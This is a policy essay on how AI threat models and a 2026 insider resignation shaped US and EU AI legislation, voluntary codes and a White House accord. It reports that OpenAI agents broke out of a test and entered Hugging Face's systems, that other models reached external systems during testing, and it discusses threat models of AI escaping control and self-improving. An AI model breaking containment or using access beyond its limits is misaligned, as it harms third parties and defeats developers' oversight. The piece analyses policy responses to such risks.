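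The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must identify systemic risks, including biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They must then model how each risk could arise, estimate it, and compare the estimate with criteria they wrote beforehand for acceptable risk.

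| Measure | What a company must do if its analysis comes out badly | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow its own published framework | California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Follow its own published framework | From January 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code | Not go ahead until the risk is acceptable by its own criteria | Since August 2026 the European Commission can fine companies that breach the AI Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

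Only the European code makes a bad result count directly against a release, but the company decides what "acceptable" means. Meta refused to sign the code. The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power, to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The American laws can still make a promise binding. If a company's framework commits it to hold back a model that reaches some threshold, releasing that model would break the law. But this gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, since a vague framework is hard to violate. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing is again only weak evidence that the law was the cause.

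Legislators in both states had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition, but amendments agreed with Hochul removed it. In both cases, politicians kept the threat models but removed the rule that would have forced a different decision.

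California has since added outside checks. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom recently enacted SB 813, under which a state agency must designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither includes the "kill switch" requirement from SB 1047. Newsom announced the laws on 9 September 2026, a day after the year's most widely read warning about AI, but the legislature had already passed both bills, so the warning did not cause their passage.

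### A resignation in September

The warning came from Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and had previously worked at OpenAI. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his shares in the company. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

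Coxon's account of the danger was not new. According to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), he talked about attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons capable of causing extinction and, most frighteningly to him, AI that makes itself more intelligent. *AI 2027* had already described all of these, along with an insider who leaks evidence of the danger to a newspaper. Congress had heard such warnings too. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a private meeting on AI, one of a series, that was partly about "doomsday scenarios". Almost three years later, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

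By September, some of the story had started to happen. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In several other incidents, models had reached external systems during their developers' tests.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with statements from lawmakers who do not often speak forcefully in AI debates.

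### The reasons lawmakers gave

Reuters presents those first statements as a response to Coxon. When lawmakers explained themselves in more detail, they tended to cite the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about Hugging Face "and other incidents of AI models going rogue", and called the company's conduct reckless. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, a Democrat challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, justified his plan by citing recent cyber disruptions and fears about AI hacking.

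Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups argued in a letter to the Senate that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. ARI (2026) published the letter.

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, gave the longest list of concerns in a November letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026): young people who cannot find a first job, families with rising energy bills, and farmers who fear that data centres will drain their water. After these, he mentions experts' warnings that a catastrophic incident is becoming more likely, but he does not name a report or a risk model. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that more than half of voters in that month's midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. After those results,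 a senator could reasonably want an AI law without having any view about extinction.

The clearest claim that Coxon changed a decision concerns a bill that Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. People who knew about the talks told Semafor, which published the story, that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

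The dates don't support that. As early as July, Thune told Reuters that he had already been working on the bill "for quite a while". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that, according to aides, it built on a bill from the previous Congress that a committee had already approved. Coxon cannot have caused a bill that was under way before anyone had heard of him. He may have changed its contents or made the senators hurry, and people in the middle of a negotiation could easily describe that as motivation.

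Even if he did make them hurry, the talks had stalled by 29 September, and Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### What an insider adds to a familiar story

Coxon had worked inside the companies and had suffered for speaking out. This made him more credible than an outside writer, who might publish the same warning whether or not it was true. It is less clear how much his warning should have changed a careful senator's mind.

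Suppose the senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as Coxon claims, and would back strict rules at 20 per cent. If a particular researcher is three times as likely to resign in protest when the danger is real, that person's resignation should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. But the senator did not choose Coxon in advance. Suppose 5,000 people at the laboratories could resign in protest, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so if the danger is small and a 3 in 5,000 chance if it is real. The chance that at least one resigns is 63 per cent if the danger is small and 95 per cent if it is real. News that somebody has resigned should raise the senator's estimate only to about 14 per cent.

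Hubinger and Marks were useful for a different reason. Coxon had made a claim about what his colleagues believed, and the two confirmed that at least some of those colleagues did believe it. The colleagues could all be mistaken about the danger, and people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs making it safe.

A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would spare staff from having to learn the subject. A better threat model probably would not have changed that decision.

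The incidents required less trust, because people could accept that OpenAI's agents had entered another company's systems without believing a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, sceptics about AI risk had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, and the incident at Hugging Face was one. It settled a contested step in the threat models by showing that AI agents would do harm outside the limits their developers had set. It was much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which such agents resist every attempt to stop them.

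Coxon also gave lawmakers a date, but Congress was in a poor position to act on it. The House had four working days left before the election, and none of the bills then in the news had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Many Democrats talked instead about what they would do in 2027.

The alarm may have mattered most as political cover for Republicans who wanted rules. Asking for them meant disagreeing with President Trump, who called the issue a "hoax", and with Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, who told reporters that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. That was easier in a week when AI researchers were on television and the heads of large AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, openly rejected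 the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to lead on rules.

Some of the apparent converts had made up their minds earlier. Nathaniel Moran, one of the Republicans who spoke up after Coxon's post, was already sponsoring a kill switch bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu, and the two used the resignation to promote it.

### Was the alarm staged?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) raise a related suspicion from the left, that calls for a slowdown could have more to do with the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending investors' money very quickly, than with safety. They also ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

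On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI published a strategy for AI safety rules and emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational" legislation. A national law could suit a large company, particularly if it replaced stricter state laws. The bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws.

But a lobbying team that is ready for a crisis can react within a day without having caused it. OpenAI had another reason to act, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face and senators were asking about it. Coxon was an unlikely messenger for an industry plot, because he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and gave up his shares. AI-related stocks fell worldwide the following Monday, after company leaders called for slower development.

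Messages showing that a company had planned the resignation would support Sacks's charge, but none are publicly known. It is much easier to believe the weaker claim that companies used the alarm to promote rules they already favoured, which would be symbolic use.

### Where the bills got their content

A frightened legislator still needs a specific proposal to put into law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and that governments act when the three come together. By then, specialists have usually been discussing the proposals for years. On this view, Coxon and Hugging Face supplied the problem and the mood, and published threat models had already supplied much of the content of the proposals.

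The draft Senate bill is consistent with this. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed letting the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. That would go beyond SB 53, because a bad result could stop a release regardless of what the company's framework said. However, Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and that definition would determine which results counted as bad.

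Other bills match particular threat models more closely. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish frameworks explaining whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control, and they introduced a bill along those lines a year before Coxon resigned. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, an obvious remedy if a developer loses control of an AI system.

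The summer's well-known incidents involved hacking, so a legislator reacting only to them would have written rules about hacking and containment. Hickenlooper's letter also asks for policies on "biorisk", which is the most telling detail. It proposes considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which no incident had demonstrated either. Both proposals must have come from people who had worked out the steps to dangers that had not yet happened. The ideas could have reached the senator through Coxon's interviews, a lobbyist or Anthropic's September report about state-sponsored weapons developers, rather than through a published threat model.

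The drafters took their list of dangers and some of their remedies from threat models, but this influence was limited. Threat models did not settle the disputes that held up the Senate bill and its rivals, such as whether a federal law should override state laws. A legislator can accept every step in a threat model that leads from a chatbot to a pandemic and still not know whether California should be allowed its own rules.

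### The White House Accord

While the senators were stuck, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance, who had not known what to say about a pause sixteen months earlier, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

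The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post and two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark. Between the post and the accord, Johnson announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The alarm therefore probably affected the timing. But officials had already shown a few companies the outline of a voluntary security framework in August, so they may have been heading towards a similar agreement anyway. Judging by his public remarks, Trump never accepted the threat model. If the alarm did lead him to sign, it changed his decision without convincing him of the threat model that was supposed to justify it.

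The accord set no dates at first. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed deadlines with the companies in December. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
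| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping its promises |

These are changes in what companies have promised to do, and outsiders will soon be able to check some of them. The accord is a weak way to make analysis affect decisions, because the commitments remain voluntary and auditors have no deadline. An audit could easily arrive too late to affect a release.

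### What the new Congress inherits

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party believes the speed of AI development demands action. Van Hollen has promised mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause. Hickenlooper wants a select committee. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* still listed the main proposals as bills waiting in committees. The new Congress, which could take them up, does not meet until January.

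Hickenlooper expects his party to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Whether a law passes therefore depends on a few Republican senators and Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
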